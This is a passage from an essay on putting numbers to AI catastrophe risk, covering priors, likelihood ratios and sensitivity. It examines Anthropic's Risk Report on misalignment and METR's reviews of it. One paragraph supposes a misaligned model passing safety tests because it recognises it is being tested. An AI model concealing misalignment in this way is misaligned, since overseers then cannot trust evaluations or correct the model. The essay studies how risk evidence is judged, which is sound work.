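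Supporters of numerical forecasts add that the alternative is usually vague language. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common expressions of likelihood, their answers varied widely. People can also misread numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. The figure would have to be about a thousand times lower for Narayanan and Kapoor to call it optimistic. But they could see how far their view was from Khan's only because she had given a number.

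Numbers also let other people check whether someone's opinions are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks that a huge cyberattack carried out with AI has a 1% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Those opinions are incoherent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a present credence of at least one in 100,000, ten times what she said. If she had said only that catastrophe was "extremely unlikely" and that such an attack would worry her, nobody could have found the mistake.

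None of this requires a single number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask for expressions of uncertainty other than probabilities. A range would have been enough in the policy example if the government had said whether the range extended above 2.75%.

### Opening a prior to criticism

A forecaster can't prove her prior to someone who rejects it, but she can make it easy to see where they disagree by reporting the prior and the likelihood ratio separately. If she says only that her credence is 4.8%, a critic can only accept or reject it. If she says that she started at 1% and that the evidence since then is five times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, he can keep her ratio and put in his own prior. Starting from 0.1% he gets 0.5%, and starting from 20% he gets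 56%. He can also dispute the ratio, or notice that she had already counted some of the evidence in her 1%.

It also helps if a forecaster shows how her result changes with the inputs, as Davidson did when he published a range of 1% to 18% for AGI by 2036 with the assumptions behind each end. For policy, the most useful figure is often the probability at which her advice would change.

A forecaster can also test her method by applying it to other subjects. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a probability of at least 5% because nobody can rule it out would, by the same argument, have to give at least 5% to aliens landing next year. A sceptic who ignores every danger that lacks both a reference class and a theory may also have to ignore nuclear escalation, which has only one war as precedent. If either of them rejects the result, the method needs another premise, and a critic can ask for reasons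 to believe that premise.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for a risk judgement step by step. Its section on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, divides the case into eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and the results of its tests on them.

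The first three of these work like a prior and the last works like new evidence, so a reader can ask how much the tests add. Suppose an aligned model would certainly pass them, and a misaligned one would pass 80% of the time because it could tell it was being tested. A pass would then lower a 5% credence in misalignment only to 4%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

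In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

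A judgement that risk is low can be useful without a probability if it gives reasons, because readers can then see when it would stop holding and what to dispute if they disagree. If the risk is low because the models are aligned, a stronger model trained in the same way might be safe too. But if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the argument weakens with each more capable model.

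Jurkovic and colleagues' review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. In November, METR had much more access and again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

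Anthropic redacted parts of the accompanying assessment of that speed-up to avoid helping competitors, and METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they would not have to trust evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions, and they could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She accepted that trade secrets would make full transparency impossible.

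When the evidence stays secret, a reader with a different prior cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from it. She can only treat METR's opinion as evidence and ask how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if the risk had been high.
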